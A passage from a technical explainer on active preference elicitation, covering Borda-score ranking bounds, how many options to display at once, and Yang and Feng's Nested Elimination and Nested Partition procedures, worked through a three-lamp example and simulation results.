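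The margin shrinks over the rounds. Heckel and colleagues choose α so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate stays within α of its true score throughout the study. If so, the algorithm never puts an option in the wrong group.

The cost depends on the *gaps*. An option's gap is the difference between its Borda score and that of the nearest option across a boundary. Heckel and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most

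constant × log(n/δ) × (sum over all options of log(2 log(2/gap)) / gap²)

comparisons. The important part is 1/gap², since the double logarithm grows extremely slowly. In the lamp population, the Borda scores are 0.70 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.325 for C. The sum of 1/gap² is 47 for finding the favourite and 109 for finding the full ranking, so the full ranking is a little more than twice as hard.

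Now suppose that a rival algorithm knows that the population follows Bradley-Terry, and has to be reliable only for such populations. Heckel and colleagues prove that it still needs an average of at least

c × log(1/(2δ)) × (sum over all options of 1/gap²)

comparisons. The constant c depends on the formula and on how lopsided the contests can be. If every pairwise probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8, c is 0.164 for Bradley-Terry and 0.169 for Thurstone's model. If the range is from 1/4 to 3/4, the constants are 0.07 and 0.079.

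The same sum appears in both bounds, so knowing the formula can save at most the logarithmic factors by which the bounds differ. To see why, suppose an option is just below a boundary in one population and just above it in another. The two populations can be almost identical except in comparisons that involve this option. When no contest is close to certain, the win probabilities in these comparisons differ roughly in proportion to the gap, so each comparison provides information roughly proportional to the gap squared. Any reliable algorithm therefore has to compare the option about 1/gap² times, even if it uses the formula. Heckel and colleagues show that for any population, some Bradley-Terry population has the same Borda scores, so Bradley-Terry populations do not have especially favourable gaps.

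"At most logarithmic" describes how the number of comparisons needed grows, and it leaves out constants, which can be large. For a Bradley-Terry population with the lamps' Borda scores and an error tolerance of 5%, the lower bound for the full ranking is only 18 comparisons. Heckel and colleagues' margin would take about 7,900 rounds to become narrow enough to separate the lamps, even if every estimate were exactly right. They acknowledge that their constants are very conservative. In a simulation with five options, a much narrower margin still kept the error within the tolerance, and it would separate the lamps after about 220 rounds. A company with three lamps therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many answers a formula would save.

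The argument also fails when some comparisons are almost certain. If Bradley-Terry scores are so far apart that the better option always wins, finding the best option becomes a sorting problem. A sorting method needs on the order of n log n comparisons, whereas Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of n² log n. For 100 options that is a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants. The algorithm needs so many more because neighbours in the ranking beat almost all the same opponents. Their Borda scores differ only because one beats the other, and the algorithm seldom compares the two because it draws opponents at random.

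This exception is wider than it may appear. In a Bradley-Terry population of ten options where each option beats the next by two to one, the first beats the last by 512 to one. For every probability to stay between 3/8 and 5/8, each option can beat the next no more than about 51% of the time on average. The lower bound therefore matters most when there are many similar options.

Assuming that a consensus ranking exists can save many comparisons, even without a formula for the choice probabilities. With ten options in the ordinal attraction model and p = 0.5, each option beats the next 67% of the time, but their Borda scores differ by only 0.037. Telling two adjacent options apart takes on the order of 1/0.037², or about 730, comparisons against random opponents, but only on the order of nine direct comparisons. An analyst who assumes a consensus ranking can therefore compare them directly.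 Heckel and colleagues' algorithm can't use this shortcut because it ranks options by Borda score, and the option that wins head to head doesn't always have the higher score.

In simulations, Heckel and colleagues compared their algorithm with two that assume more about how people choose. The task was to find the best of ten options with an error tolerance of 10%. PLPAC sorts the options on the assumption that the multinomial logit model holds, and Beat the Mean relies on conditions such as strong stochastic transitivity, which the Bradley-Terry model satisfies. In Bradley-Terry populations, Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needed fewer comparisons than either of the others, unless the outcome of the most lopsided contest was close to certain, in which case both of the others needed fewer.

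They then took a Bradley-Terry population and replaced a fraction of its pairwise probabilities with random numbers between 0 and 1. Their own algorithm still found the option with the highest Borda score, within the error tolerance, however many entries they replaced. The other two algorithms began to fail even at slight deviations from Bradley-Terry. As the fraction grew, their error rates and the number of comparisons they needed became very large.

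The test is harsh on the rivals. A random entry can turn a narrow favourite into a near-certain loser, and real departures from Bradley-Terry may be milder and more regular. Heckel and colleagues also counted any answer other than the Borda winner as an error, although a changed population may have a different Condorcet winner. Even so, the rivals' guarantees did not protect against errors once their assumptions failed. For a company that can repeat each comparison many times and has no near-certain contests, a possible logarithmic reduction in the number of comparisons is a poor reason to accept that risk. An analyst has more reason to assume some structure when each pair appears only once, as is usual in training data for reward models, because the answers cannot be connected without it.

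### What active collection saves

Choosing comparisons actively can save many more of them than assuming a formula for how people choose. Heckel and colleagues compare their active algorithm with a passive design that draws pairs at random in advance and ranks options by their total wins. To find the top k of n options, the passive design needs on the order of n log n / gap² comparisons, where the gap is the difference in Borda score between the options ranked k and k + 1. No passive method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

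Suppose that ten options have Borda scores spaced 0.05 apart and the company wants only the favourite. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the passive method needs 10/0.05², or 4,000, choices. The active method needs the sum of 1/gap², which is about 1,000, because the weakest options drop out early. The active method's advantage grows with the number of options, n. If the spacing is about 1/n, the number of choices needed grows like n³ for the passive method and n² for the active one.

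The gain depends on how the scores are distributed. It disappears if one option is better than nine equally good others, since all nine are then equally hard to rule out. Heckel and colleagues looked at two online surveys, one about New York City's environment and one about education, in which people compared pairs of proposals. They concluded from the wide spread of the estimated scores that active collection would have needed far fewer answers.

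For a full ranking, evenly spaced scores offer no such gain, because every option has an equally close neighbour and none can be dropped early. Active collection helps when a few neighbours are much closer than the rest. If neighbouring options in the ten-option ranking were at least 0.05 apart, except for one pair only 0.005 apart, a passive design would have to collect enough data on every option to separate that pair, a total of 400,000 on the same scale. An active design would collect that much only on the two close options, for a total of about 83,000.

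## Choosing how many options to show at once

Heckel and colleagues' algorithm compares options two at a time. A company with ten lamp designs could instead show each visitor five of them, or all ten. Each choice from a large set tests many designs, but visitors' choices are spread across all of them, so few help determine which of the top two is more popular. Showing a pair compares those two designs more precisely but provides no information about the other eight. The better set size depends on how people choose.

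### How much one answer can reveal

In the hardest population for p = 0.5, the ordinal attraction population with the order A, B, C, lamps A, B and C get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the picks from the full display, and the better lamp in any pair gets 2/3. Before the company can safely name A as the favourite, it has to use its data to rule out every p-separable population with a different favourite. One such population follows the same model with the order B, A, C.

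Suppose a visitor sees only A and B. A pick of A is twice as likely in the true population as in the alternative, and a pick of B is half as likely. If we measure evidence by the natural logarithm of this ratio, a pick of A adds log 2 in favour of the true population and a pick of B subtracts log 2. The average pick therefore adds (2/3 − 1/3) × log 2, or 0.231. In the full display the average is only (4/7 − 2/7) × log 2, or 0.198, because one visitor in seven picks C, which is equally likely in both populations and so adds no evidence.

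This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two populations for a display set S:

D(S) = sum over options i in S of P(i from S) × log(P(i from S) / P′(i from S))

where P is the true population and P′ the alternative. Another alternative has the order C, A, B, and here the full display does much better than any pair:

| Display set | Evidence against B, A, C | Evidence against C, A, B |
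|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.198 | 0.396 |
| A and B | 0.231 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.231 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.231 |

A procedure with error tolerance delta must name A with probability at least 1 − delta in the true population, and at most delta in any population with another favourite. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier proved an inequality for bandits which implies that, to meet both requirements, the company needs answers that supply, on average, evidence of at least log(1/delta) − log 2.4. For an error tolerance of 5%, that is 2.12.

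The average total is the number of answers multiplied by the average divergence of the sets on display. It has to reach 2.12 against every alternative, so the alternative with the smallest divergence determines the cost. The company can't choose the alternative, but it can choose how often to show each set. The best it can do is

I = max over mixes of display sets, min over alternatives, of (sum over sets S of share of S × D(S))

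and the lower bound follows:

average number of answers ≥ (log(1/delta) − log 2.4) / I

Yang and Feng credit this bound to Feng, Caldentey and Ryan, and trace the idea to work by Herman Chernoff in 1959.

In the three-lamp example, a company that shows only pairs must divide its answers between the two columns of the table. The best division gives 0.116 per answer against each alternative, so the company needs at least 18 answers. If it shows only the full display, the hardest alternative to rule out is the order B, A, C, at 0.198 per answer, and the lower bound is 10.7 answers. The best mix shows the full display 54% of the time and the pair A and B 46%, which gives 0.213 per answer against both alternatives and lowers the bound to 9.9.

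### The best mix for the hardest population

The mix in this example never shows just A and C, or just B and C. Feng, Caldentey and Ryan proved more generally that, for an ordinal attraction population, the best mix for finding the favourite uses only nested sets of top options: the top two, the top three, and so on up to the full set. The company needs the full set to rule out the weakest options, but it doesn't need many answers for this because weak options rarely win a large display. It can use the remaining answers for smaller sets that show only the close rivals.

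With ten options and p = 0.5, the formula gives 44% of the answers to the top pair, 30% to the full set, 14% to the top three and only 12% to the six sizes in between. With p = 0.9, where neighbours are much harder to separate, the top pair gets 48%, the top three 18% and the full set 10%. The following lower bounds are for ten options and an error tolerance of 5%:

| Sets the company may show | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
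|---|---|---|
| Best mix | 10 answers | 514 answers |
| Full display only | 12 answers | 1,311 answers |
| Pairs only | 83 answers | 3,441 answers |

Pairs do badly in both columns because each of the nine rivals needs its own comparisons. The full display is almost as good as the best mix when p is low, but needs two and a half times as many visitors when p is 0.9. Most of those extra visitors are needed to tell the top two options apart, because about two-thirds of visitors who see the full display pick something else.

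These are lower bounds, and a real procedure will need more answers. It also has to start without knowing the ranking. The best mix shows the top pair often, but the company doesn't yet know which two options those are.

### The myopic tracking policy

Feng and colleagues address this problem with the *myopic tracking policy*. After each answer, the policy finds the ranking that best fits the data so far, then draws the next display set at random so that the sets shown approach the best mix for the hardest population. Feng and colleagues describe the policy as roughly alternating in practice between showing all the options and showing a pair. The ten-option shares above make this plausible for p = 0.5, where full displays and pairs together account for about three-quarters of the answers.

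Feng and colleagues prove that the policy is *worst-case asymptotically optimal*. As the error tolerance delta shrinks towards zero, the average number of answers grows in proportion to log(1/delta), and no reliable policy has a smaller constant of proportionality in its worst population.

Yang and Feng point out two limits to this guarantee. It is no stronger for easier populations than for the hardest one. It also allows an extra term that grows more slowly than log(1/delta) but may still be large at an ordinary tolerance such as 5%, so the guarantee is of little use for a poll run at that tolerance.

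The policy is also slow to compute, because at every step it has to solve two combinatorial problems: finding the best-fitting ranking, and measuring how strongly the data support it over rankings with a different favourite. Yang and Feng timed complete runs on the hardest populations with p = 0.9 and an error tolerance of 1%. The policy took 23 seconds for five options, 108 seconds for ten and 401 seconds for fifteen. Their own Nested Elimination algorithm, which builds the nesting into its display rule, took less than 0.2 seconds in each case. Seven minutes is tolerable for a single poll, but the time almost quadruples between ten and fifteen options, so a company with fifty designs would need another method.

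A company also cannot avoid these problems by computing the best mix for its actual population. For a general population, this means maximising over every possible mix of the 1,013 display sets that ten options allow and, for each mix, minimising over every p-separable population with a different favourite. Yang and Feng consider this impractical. The hardest population is useful partly because its solution is known. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues, also treats a study design as a probability distribution over the lists that people see. This approach is relevant to experiments in which people rank several AI answers.

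### Set size under the multinomial logit model

For the multinomial logit model, the advantage of large sets seems to vanish. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study how to find a near-best option, meaning one that beats the best option with a probability above 1/2 − epsilon. They prove that if every display set has k of the n options and each person picks one, any reliable procedure needs, in some populations, on the order of

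(n / epsilon²) × log(1/delta)

answers. The size k doesn't appear in the formula. They also give an algorithm that achieves this order when it may show sets of any size up to k. The algorithm divides the options into groups, shows each group a fixed number of times, drops the options with fewer picks than the group's median, and regroups the rest until one is left.

The populations behind the lower bound have one favourite and n − 1 equally good rivals just behind it. Suppose the company shows the favourite with nine rivals. Each option gets about a tenth of the picks, so about a fifth of the answers go to either the favourite or a particular rival, and only these compare the two directly. Across the nine rivals, an average answer therefore contains 9 × 0.2, or 1.8, direct comparisons with the favourite, whereas an answer from a pair that includes the favourite contains one. By this count,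 even a display of a thousand options would yield fewer than two, and the theorem ignores constant factors of this kind.

Larger sets help more when one option is much stronger than its rivals, because nearly everyone picks it and each pick counts against every rival in the set. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) gives a bound that depends on the options' actual strengths, which are the exponentials of their scores, scaled so that the best option has strength 1. Set size k affects the bound through a factor equal to the total strength of the k strongest options, divided by k. If every rival has strength 0.99, this factor is 0.995 for pairs and 0.991 for sets of ten, so showing ten options gains almost nothing. If every rival has strength 0.01, the factor is 0.505 for pairs and 0.109 for sets of ten. Apart from a logarithmic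 term, the bound for sets of ten is then less than a quarter of the bound for pairs.

Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits*, look for an option that people pick at least as often as any other in every set of size k that contains it. If this option leads every other by at least h in choice probability, they need on the order of n / (h² k) answers to find it, ignoring logarithmic factors. Larger sets therefore save answers when h is fixed, which seems at first to contradict the formula without k.

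But h rarely stays fixed as sets grow. If a lamp beats each of nine equal rivals 55% of the time, it leads by ten percentage points in a pair. When all ten are shown, the multinomial logit model gives the lamp 12.0% of the picks and each rival 9.8%, a lead of only 2.2 points. Haddenhorst and colleagues also have a bound for this model, which multiplies n / (h² k) by (1/k + h). When all the options are close, h is about 4 × epsilon / k. Substituting this into their bound cancels k, except in logarithmic factors, and leaves n / epsilon², as Saha and Gopalan found.

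### Why the two models disagree

In a multinomial logit population where A, B and C have strengths 1, 1/2 and 1/4, people shown all three options pick them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the time, as in the ordinal attraction population with p = 0.5. The two populations also choose at the same rates between A and B and between B and C. They differ only when choosing between A and C, where 80% prefer A in the multinomial logit population and 67% in the ordinal attraction population.

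The multinomial logit model has independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the odds of choosing A over C are 1 to p² in both the pair and the full display. Under ordinal attraction, the odds are 1 to p in the pair, where C ranks second, and 1 to p² in the full display, where B ranks between them. The full display is equally informative in both populations, but the pair is less informative under ordinal attraction. For example, with ten options and p = 0.9 under ordinal attraction, only 53% of people choose the first option over the tenth when shown just those two, but people shown all ten choose the first 2.6 times as often as the tenth.

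The researchers also consider different worst cases. Saha and Gopalan allow all the rivals to be equally good, which makes large sets unhelpful. Yang and Feng's p-separable family excludes such ties, so a population of ten always contains some options that do clearly worse in the full display, and the company can discard these with few answers.

Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, show that the result for multinomial logit doesn't depend on the constant odds. They consider random utility models whose random amounts are independent and may follow many distributions, including the normal and the exponential. Of the distributions they analyse, only the Gumbel gives independence of irrelevant alternatives.

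In place of constant odds, they use the *minimum advantage ratio*, the lowest odds of one option over another in any set of size k that contains both. If this ratio exceeds 1 by an amount at least proportional to the score difference, a simple procedure works. It divides the options into groups of k, shows each group many times, keeps only the option with the most picks, and repeats the process with the survivors. It needs on the order of

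(n / (c² × epsilon²)) × log(k/delta)

answers, where epsilon is now a tolerance for the score and c describes how strongly the odds respond to score differences. Set size appears only inside the logarithm. Saha and Gopalan prove a lower bound that matches except for this logarithmic dependence on k.

Their lower bound uses multinomial logit populations, however, so larger sets may still help under another distribution. If the random amounts are normally distributed, a lamp that beats each of nine equal rivals 55% of the time in pairs has odds of 1.22 to 1 against each one. When all ten are displayed together, those odds rise to about 1.35 to 1. This happens because winning against nine rivals takes an unusually high total, and a small advantage in score matters more at the extremes of a normal curve. The theory also requires independent random amounts, which rules out near copies such as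 the red and blue buses. Saha and Gopalan leave correlated amounts for future work.

### Asking for a ranking instead of one pick

A company can also learn more from a large set by asking each visitor to rank the best few options. Under the multinomial logit model, Saha and Gopalan show that if people rank their top m options, the lower bound falls by a factor of m, to the order of (n / (m × epsilon²)) × log(1/delta). Their algorithms come within logarithmic factors of this bound. In their 2020 paper, they prove the same reduction for the wider class of random utility models.

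The algorithms use *rank breaking*, which turns a ranking into pairwise results. If someone sees five lamps and picks one, that lamp beats four others. If the person also names a second choice, the second lamp beats the remaining three, for a total of seven pairwise results. In general, a ranking of the top m out of k options yields m(m − 1)/2 + m(k − m) results. Because these results are not independent, the saving is a factor of m rather than the ratio of the two counts.

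The factor of m applies to the number of answers, not the effort of giving them. If ranking three lamps takes three times as long as picking one, and the company pays for time, ranking saves it little beyond the cost of recruiting people. The theory also assumes that people make their second choice as a fresh pick from the remaining options, with the same care as the first. This assumption fails when the population is made up of types. In the 40/35/25 population from earlier, 65% of people prefer B to C, but everyone who ranks A first ranks B second. Their second choices reflect their type, so the company would be wrong to count them as new draws from the whole population.

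### Choosing a size in practice

The company's target may already determine which sets to show. The company can choose the set size for efficiency only if it assumes something that connects choices from different sets, such as a consensus ranking.

In that case, if there are many options and most are probably weak, it makes sense to start with large sets and move to smaller ones as weak options are ruled out. This order follows the best mix of set sizes for the hardest population. The multinomial logit results give no strong reason against it, since under that model large sets help when the rivals are weak and do little harm when they are close. If earlier research has already left only a few close contenders, set size matters much less, and the company can use whichever size visitors find easiest to answer.

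The theory also assumes that people compare ten lamps as carefully as two. If a crowded page makes them careless, p rises for the large display. In the ten-option example with p = 0.5, the full display alone still beats pairs until its p reaches about 0.72. With three options the limit is just under 0.6, so a smaller rise in p removes the advantage. A company can test for carelessness by showing some visitors all ten designs and others a pair of likely leaders, then checking whether the leader's margin over its rival is much narrower in the large display. A narrower margin could also mean that a third design takes more picks from the leader than from the rival, but either way the large display is worse for separating those two.

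A company that suspects some designs are near copies should also vary which ones appear together. *Experimental Assortments for Choice Estimation and Nest Identification* (2026) studies the nested logit model, in which options form groups of close substitutes. If two lamps always appear together or not at all, as happens when customers see only the full display, the company cannot tell from their choices whether the lamps are close substitutes, because a model that groups them and a model that treats them as unrelated can give the same choice probabilities for every set shown. So for every pair of options, at least one set must include one without the other. This means each option needs a different pattern of appearances across the sets. Since t sets allow at most 2^t patterns, ten options need at least four different sets.

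## Finding the best option by elimination

A company cannot follow the best mix of display sets because it does not yet know which options are at the top. Nested Elimination, a procedure introduced by Yang and Feng (2023), instead starts by displaying every option and drops options as the votes come in.

### The rule

The company sets a threshold M before the study starts. It then repeats four steps until one option is left:

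1. Show the next visitor all the surviving options.
2. Add one vote to the option the visitor picks. Votes accumulate over the whole study, and the company never resets them.
3. Sort the survivors by votes and look for the smallest k that satisfies

   (total votes of the top k) − k × (votes of the option in place k + 1) ≥ M

4. If there is such a k, keep the top k options and drop the others.

Equivalently, when m options survive, the test eliminates the one with the fewest votes as soon as it is M/m votes below the survivors' average. With two survivors, the leader wins when it is M votes ahead.

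In an example with three lamps and M = 6, A has five votes, B has three and C has one after nine visitors. The company first checks the condition for k = 1, which fails because A leads B by only two. For k = 2, the top two have eight votes, and subtracting twice C's one vote leaves six, so the company drops C. Visitors now see only A and B, and A keeps its lead of two. If six of the next eight visitors pick A, the totals are eleven and five, and the study ends with A as the favourite after 17 answers.

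In the full display of three lamps, the procedure eliminates the last-placed lamp after six answers if nobody has picked it, after nine if it has one vote, and after twelve if it has two. It can also eliminate several lamps at once. For example, if the first six visitors all pick A, the condition holds for k = 1 and the study ends.

### Setting the threshold

Yang and Feng prove that the error probability is at most delta for every p-separable population if

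M = [log(1/delta) + log(2^(K − 1) − 1)] / log(1/p)

where K is the number of options. Votes are whole numbers, so the company rounds M up. With three options, p = 0.5 and an error tolerance of 5%, the formula gives (3.00 + 1.10) / 0.693, or 5.9, which is why the example used M = 6.

If the population is the hardest one for p = 0.5, lamps A, B and C get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the picks from the full display. We can estimate the length of the study by treating the votes as if they arrived at exactly these rates. C is eliminated when the votes for A and B minus twice the votes for C reach six. This difference grows by 6/7 − 2/7, or 4/7, per answer, so it reaches six after 10.5 answers. A then has six votes and B has three. With only A and B displayed, A's lead grows by a third of a vote per answer, so it takes nine more answers to go from three to six. The total is 19.5 answers.

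Of these answers, 54% come from the full display and 46% from the pair. These are exactly the shares in the best mix for this population, and the company reached them without calculating that mix.

A company that used only pairs could test A against B and then the winner against C, allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each test. Each test would require a lead of six votes and take about 18 answers, or 36 in total. Nested Elimination needs fewer answers because those that rule out C also help separate A from B. If the company reset the votes to zero after dropping C, it would need 18 answers for the final pair instead of nine.

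### Why the rule works

With two options, the study is the gambler's ruin problem. A gambler wins or loses one dollar per round and stops when M dollars ahead or M dollars behind. Ma (2026), in *First Step Analysis*, solves the problem by looking one round ahead: the chance of eventually winning from any position is the average of the chances from the two neighbouring positions, weighted by the probability of moving to each. If r is the worse option's choice probability divided by the better one's, the solution for a study that starts level is

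error probability = r^M / (1 + r^M)

For r = 0.5 and M = 6, this is 1/65, or 1.5%. The exact average length is 17.4 answers, so the estimate of 18 was slightly too high.

With three options, the votes follow a random walk in two dimensions, since only the differences between the totals matter. Yang and Feng picture the walk starting in the middle of a triangle. Each side corresponds to dropping one option, and when the walk reaches a side, the study continues as a gambler's ruin between the other two. The votes carry over, so the second walk starts where the first one ended.

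The elimination rule comes from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Yang and Feng derive it by assuming the population follows the ordinal attraction model. With p = 0.5, each place down the population's ranking of the displayed options halves an option's chance of being picked. If the ranking is A, B, C, the probability of five votes for A, three for B and one for C is proportional to (1/2)^(0×5 + 1×3 + 2×1), or (1/2)^5. Among the rankings with C first, C, A, B fits best, giving (1/2)^(1×5 + 2×3 + 0×1), or (1/2)^11. The votes are therefore 2^6, or 64, times as probable if A is the favourite as if C is.

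In general, this ratio is (1/p) raised to the power of the quantity in the elimination rule. The quantity reaches M when the ratio reaches (2^(K − 1) − 1)/delta, which is 60 for three options and a tolerance of 5%. Rounding M up to six raises the required ratio to 64.

The test checks only whether C could be the favourite, not whether it is the worst lamp. Under the order A, C, B, the same votes have a probability proportional to (1/2)^7, so the evidence that C ranks below B is only four to one. A company that wanted to be sure of C's place before dropping it would have to wait much longer, which Yang and Feng consider overly cautious when the aim is to find the favourite.

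The rule can use plain vote totals because all the survivors have been on display together since the start. It can combine votes from different displays without assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives. The odds of A over B may change when C is removed, but in a p-separable population B gets at most p times as many picks as A on average, with or without C.

### Why the error stays below the tolerance

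The likelihood-ratio argument uses the hardest population, but the guarantee has to hold for all p-separable populations. Yang and Feng prove that it does with *supermartingales*, quantities whose expected next value is never higher than their current value.

For three lamps and p = 0.5, consider the quantity 2^(votes for B + votes for C − 2 × votes for A). It starts at 1. A vote for A divides it by four, and a vote for B or C doubles it. In the hardest population, the next vote goes to A with probability 4/7 and to B or C with probability 3/7, so on average the vote multiplies the quantity by 4/7 × 1/4 + 3/7 × 2 = 1. The quantity's expected value therefore stays at 1. If A is the first lamp eliminated, the quantity is 2^6 = 64 at that moment. Since the quantity is never negative and has an average of 1, the probability that it equals 64 then is at most 1/64, so the company eliminates A from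 the full display at most 1.6% of the time.

A can also lose to B after C is eliminated, or to C after B is eliminated. By the same argument, using 2^(votes for B − votes for A) in the first case and 2^(votes for C − votes for A) in the second, each has probability at most 1/64. Together with the earlier case, the total is at most 3/64, or 4.7%, which is within the 5% tolerance. In other p-separable populations, A's share of the picks is large enough that the expected values are the same or lower, so the limits still hold.

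The term 2^(K − 1) − 1 in the formula for M counts the sets of rivals that the favourite could be facing when the company wrongly drops it. Adding the largest possible probability for every set is cautious, because the favourite meets only a few of them in any one study. In Yang and Feng's simulations, the error rate was always below the tolerance.

### The average number of answers

Yang and Feng's main theorem bounds the average length of the study for each p-separable population:

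average number of answers ≤ log(1/delta) / I + C

Here I is a rate and C is a constant. Both depend on the population, but C does not depend on delta. I comes from the same calculation as the estimate of 19.5 answers. That study takes 3.25 answers per unit of M, so I is log 2 / 3.25, or 0.213.

Clearer preferences shorten the study even if the company does not know them in advance. The original lamp population is p-separable for p = 0.7, so M is 12. By the same estimate, the study takes about 51 answers, while the hardest population for p = 0.7 would take 76. The myopic tracking policy of Feng and colleagues has no tighter bound for easier populations.

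In the hardest population, I equals the rate in the information lower bound, so Nested Elimination is *worst-case asymptotically optimal*. It is optimal in a stronger sense than the myopic tracking policy. As delta shrinks, the average number of answers Nested Elimination needs in the hardest population stays within a fixed amount of the lower bound, whereas the myopic tracking policy's guarantee allows the difference to keep growing.

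The fixed number can be large, however. The following figures are for ten options in the hardest population, with an error tolerance of 5%:

| Procedure | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 10 answers | 514 answers |
| Nested Elimination | 48 answers | 2,249 answers |
| Nine separate pairwise tests | 216 answers | 8,550 answers |

Nested Elimination needs about a quarter as many answers as the pairwise tests, but more than four times the lower bound. Most of its threshold comes from the number of options, which contributes log(2^9 − 1) = 6.2, while the tolerance contributes log(1/delta) = 3.0. If the company reduced the tolerance to one in a million, the lower bound for p = 0.5 would rise to 64 answers and Nested Elimination's average to about 99. The difference would still be about 35 answers, but it would be much smaller relative to the bound. At a tolerance of 5%, the theorem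 does not rule out a procedure that is several times faster.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee the shortest possible study for easier populations. Suppose three lamps on one page confuse people, so that they pick A, B and C 37.0%, 33.2% and 29.8% of the time, but 95% choose the better lamp in any pair. This population is p-separable for p = 0.9, which makes M equal to 39. Nested Elimination would collect about 368 answers on the full display before dropping C, and about 396 in total. Two pairwise tests would need about 78. Worst-case optimality is therefore not a good reason for a company to start with large displays if it expects them to confuse people. The guarantee doesn't cover populations with no consensus ranking, where groups disagree.

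### Simulated studies

Yang and Feng compared Nested Elimination with the myopic tracking policy in simulations and averaged 512 studies for each setting. They used the hardest populations for p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, with five, ten and fifteen options. Nested Elimination needed fewer answers at every error tolerance they tried, and its advantage was clearest when the tolerance was only moderately small.

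Part of this advantage comes from the stopping thresholds. For the myopic tracking policy, Yang and Feng used the threshold from the experiments of Feng and colleagues, which is log(1/delta) + log((K − 1) × (K − 1)!) on the log-likelihood scale. With ten options and a tolerance of 1%, this is 19.6, compared with 10.8 for Nested Elimination, so the older policy needed almost twice as much evidence before it could stop. The experiments do not show how the two policies' ways of choosing display sets would compare if both used the same threshold.

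The difference in computing time is much larger. With fifteen options, Nested Elimination takes 0.14 seconds, compared with the 401 seconds mentioned above, because it only has to sort the votes and check one inequality after each answer.

Yang and Feng also varied M directly and compared the average length in simulations with the rate in their theorem, for the hardest populations and for two others based on real data. The two curves almost coincided as M increased. This supports using the estimates above to plan a study, particularly when M is large.

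The real data were 823 people's rankings of four films from the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, and 143 rankings of eight candidate logos for the Debian operating system. Yang and Feng treated each person's top-ranked option as a pick from the full set, fitted a multinomial logit model to these picks, and simulated new visitors from the model with p set to 0.9. Nested Elimination again needed fewer answers than the myopic tracking policy in both populations.

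These two tests are less realistic than the data suggest. When all the picks come from the full set, the fitted model copies each option's share of first choices, and the choice probabilities for every smaller set come from its formula. The simulated visitors therefore had a consensus ranking by construction. The simulations did not use the lower places in the original rankings, which could have shown how these people would choose once their favourite was gone. The results are evidence about speed in populations that meet the assumptions. They do not show whether film viewers or Debian's users meet those assumptions.

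### Guessing p

The company has to choose p before it has any data. Yang and Feng's guarantees still hold if the guess is too high, but the study takes longer.

With five options and an error tolerance of 1%, M is 15 for p = 0.6 and 70 for p = 0.9. Suppose the population is the hardest one for p = 0.6. The company needs about 70 answers if it guesses p correctly and about 326 if it guesses 0.9. With the higher guess, the result is still at least as reliable as the company wanted.

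A low guess can make the result unreliable. If the true value is 0.9 and the company guesses 0.6, it stops when one of the last two options leads by 15. Even if these two are the best pair and start tied, the company names the wrong one 17% of the time. It can't tell from the vote totals at that point that the threshold was too low, because a lead of 15 could come from a clear preference or a lucky run.

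The number of extra answers a high guess requires depends on the actual population, not on the hardest one for the guessed value. With a tolerance of 5%, the original lamp study takes about 165 answers with p = 0.9, compared with 51 with p = 0.7. The hardest population for p = 0.9 would take 854. A cautious company can therefore plan for the hardest population and will often finish sooner.

The company can choose p by deciding how small a difference would matter commercially. A value of 0.9 corresponds to a majority of 52.6% in a pair. If A and B are the only options and A's true majority is 51%, stopping at a lead of 39 picks B about 17% of the time. This exceeds the 5% tolerance, but the company would still be making a lamp almost as popular as the favourite.

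The proof of the error bound only requires that any m displayed rivals together get at most p + p² + … + p^m times as many picks as the favourite. This is weaker than the definition of p, which seems to require a value close to 1 whenever any two options are nearly tied, even two that nobody expects to win. If A is twice as popular as each of two tied rivals, the rivals together match A's share, so p + p² has to be at least 1, and p = 0.62 is enough. With nine tied rivals, each half as popular as A, the company would need p = 0.86. Near copies among the losing designs therefore lengthen the study but don't invalidate it, provided the company allows for them when it sets p.

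Yang and Feng leave open how to design a version that doesn't need p. No fixed lead M is enough, because in a close enough race the wrong option often gets M votes ahead first. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) solves the problem for pairs by working in rounds that detect smaller and smaller differences. In each round, the researcher finds an option that is probably close to the best and drops the options that are clearly worse than it. The error tolerances for all the rounds add up to at most delta, so the procedure can continue until only the best option is left, however close the race.

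For each losing option, the procedure that works in rounds needs on the order of (1/gap²) × (log(1/delta) + log log(1/gap)) comparisons, where the gap is the difference between 50% and the option's chance of beating the best one. For a pair with a small gap, the number of comparisons Nested Elimination needs grows in proportion to 1/(guessed gap × true gap). A company that guesses a gap ten times smaller than the true one therefore needs about ten times as many answers as it would with a correct guess. The procedure that works in rounds avoids this increase, but it does not benefit from large displays, and its bound omits constants that may be large.

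Saha and Gopalan have a procedure for larger display sets. The number of choices it needs also depends on the actual gaps, but it assumes the multinomial logit model. They also study that model with a fixed budget, where Nested Elimination has no guarantee. If the money runs out while several lamps are still on display, the company can pick the one with the most votes, but Yang and Feng's theorem does not give the probability that this lamp is the favourite.

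## Recovering the full ranking or the spread of opinion

A company that plans to launch several lamps needs to know more than which one is the favourite. Nested Elimination drops a lamp once the votes show that it is not the favourite. In the earlier example, it dropped C when the evidence that C ranked below B was only four to one. To rank all the lamps, the company needs a different rule that determines the order of every pair of neighbours in the ranking.

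### Nested Partition

Yang and Feng call their rule for the full ranking Nested Partition. It starts with all the options in one group:

1. Show the next visitor every option in the current group.
2. Add one vote to the option the visitor picks. Votes carry over from one display to the next.
3. Sort the group by votes. If two neighbours in this order differ by at least M votes, split the group between them and rank everything in the upper part above everything in the lower part.
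4. Repeat the process within each part until every part contains a single option.

The error probability is at most delta for every p-separable population if

M = [log(1/delta) + log(K − 1)] / log(1/p)

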